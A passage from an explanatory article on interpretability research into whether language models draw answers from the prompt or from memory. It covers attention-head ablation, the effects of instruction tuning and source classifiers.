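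Brink and colleagues checked whether the classifier was only detecting familiar facts or the presence of the right name in the prompt. When a model knew a fact and also had a passage that stated it, the classifier attributed 87.1% of the answers to the prompt, so it wasn't just detecting familiar facts. They then paired known facts with unrelated passages that contained the right name. The linear classifier's score fell to 0.72 and a more complex one's fell to 0.54, little better than guessing, so the name's presence evidently influences the result. The models may have read the answer from the passage in most of the 87.1%, or the classifier may have been responding to the name. The removal test can't distinguish between these explanations, because the model would give the same answer without the passage.

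### Heads for the prompt and heads for memory

If some parts of a model took facts only from the prompt and others only from memory, a researcher could trace an answer to its source by checking which parts produced it. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, seemed to have found such parts among the attention heads, which are units that perform attention in parallel within each layer. In the later layers of older models such as GPT-2 XL, "context heads" picked up a false answer from the prompt, and "memory heads" retrieved the original one. Across eight models, switching off selected heads raised the share of memory-based answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, and switching off others raised the share of prompt-based answers from 50.3% to 88.8%.

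The main experiments used only single-sentence conflicts. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025) compared these with coherent paragraphs that supported the same false answer. In Gemma-2b, two of the four most influential context heads had the opposite effect when the conflict was a paragraph. Li and colleagues conclude that many influential heads can promote either the prompt's answer or the learned one, depending on the input.

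The heads also affect one another. Li and colleagues selected heads that each made the remembered answer more likely when switched off alone. With a false paragraph in the prompt, switching off the best three raised the probability of the remembered answer from 0.03 to 0.24, but switching off the best ten raised it only to 0.14. Testing a head alone therefore doesn't reliably show how much it contributes to an ordinary answer.

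### What instruction tuning changes

Most chatbots have had further training to follow instructions, known as instruction tuning. Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) examined in *Rewired or Gated?* whether instruction tuning replaces the heads involved in conflicts. They compared the original and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 3 to 4 billion weights. The table shows how often each version followed a false statement in the prompt.

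| Model | One sentence, original | One sentence, tuned | Coherent passage, original | Coherent passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5% | 26.3% | 98.3% | 95.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 64.5% | 22.0% | 100% | 87.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0% | 36.9% | 99.7% | 99.2% |

Tuning made the models much more likely to reject a bare false claim, but they still accepted most false claims in a coherent passage.

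Pandere and colleagues found that tuning changed how strongly the heads acted more than which heads mattered. They measured the overlap between the important heads before and after tuning by dividing the number important in both versions by the number important in either. The overlap averaged 0.60 to 0.82, depending on the model. Two lists of ten heads with nine in common would score 0.82. The important heads stayed in the later layers, and only two or three per model switched between favouring the prompt and favouring memory.

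Switching off five context heads confirmed that they affected the answers. In the original Gemma, the share of answers that followed the prompt fell by 83 percentage points. Switching off five random heads from the same part of the network made almost no difference on average. In the tuned version, which followed the prompt less often to begin with, the share fell by 34 points when the context heads were switched off.

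The results may not apply to every tuned model. All the answers were single tokens, most of the questions were about athletes' sports, and the prompts left out the conversation format that tuned models normally receive. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the effect of further training varies between model families. Still, much the same heads are involved whether the model gives the prompt's answer or the remembered one, so finding that a head was active does not identify the source of a particular answer. Pandere and colleagues expect tools developed on an original model to work on its tuned version. They did not test source classifiers, which might need recalibrating because the strength of the heads has changed.

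### When both sources agree

Jin and colleagues also tested prompts with one statement that supported the model's memory and one that contradicted it. GPT-2 XL gave the remembered answer 97.6% of the time. By blocking attention to different parts of the prompt, they found that the model was copying this answer from the supporting statement and no longer extracting it from its knowledge of the country. This fits Brink's 87.1%, although GPT-2 XL dates from 2019 and the prompt also contained a false statement.

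In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) reached a different result with three newer models. They argue that a single scale running from prompt to memory is too simple, because an answer that draws heavily on both would look the same as one that draws on neither. They fitted two directions in the model's internal vectors, one for each source. The vectors leaned towards the memory direction when the sources agreed and towards the prompt direction when they conflicted.

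Their final score partly undoes this improvement. They report c/(c + p) and p/(c + p), where c is the strength along the prompt direction and p is the strength along the memory direction, so an answer with c = p = 10 and one with c = p = 0.1 both score 0.5. They also fitted the directions using prompts that told the model to rely only on the context or only on its memory, so the directions may partly reflect how the model responds to instructions.

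The three studies used different models and measures, and none could check its result against answers whose source was known. When an answer appears in both the prompt and the fine-tuning data, there is not yet a reliable way to tell which one the model used.

### How confident can a reader be?

A reader can tell the source of an answer from its wording only if they know that one source lacked the fact. If a chatbot gives an order number that exists only in a customer's file, the number almost certainly came from the prompt. But if it names Paris as the capital of France, the fact could have come from either the prompt or training.

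Repeating the question without the passage helps more. If the passage states the answer and the model never gives it in these repeats, the passage was probably necessary. Four repeats leave some doubt, since a model with an even chance of giving the answer unaided would miss it all four times in 6% of cases. With ten repeats, this falls to 0.1%. If the model keeps giving the answer without the passage, the passage was unnecessary, but the model may still have used it for the original answer.

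Activations can add evidence, but most users of commercial models cannot access them. As with behavioural signatures, the rarer source is harder to identify. If a classifier is right 95% of the time for both sources and nine answers in ten come from the prompt, only 68% of the answers it attributes to the weights really come from there. This figure applies only when a single source held the fact. Tracing an answer to particular weights is harder still. Augenstein notes that the methods for this are expensive and need access to all the weights, and that applying them to only some can give contradictory results.

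Many users don't need to know which source produced an answer. Trinh and colleagues distinguish what contributed to an answer from what supports it. A customer who wants to check that the capital is Paris can look in the document, whether or not the chatbot used it. A company that wants to know whether changing the document would change the answer can make the change and ask again.
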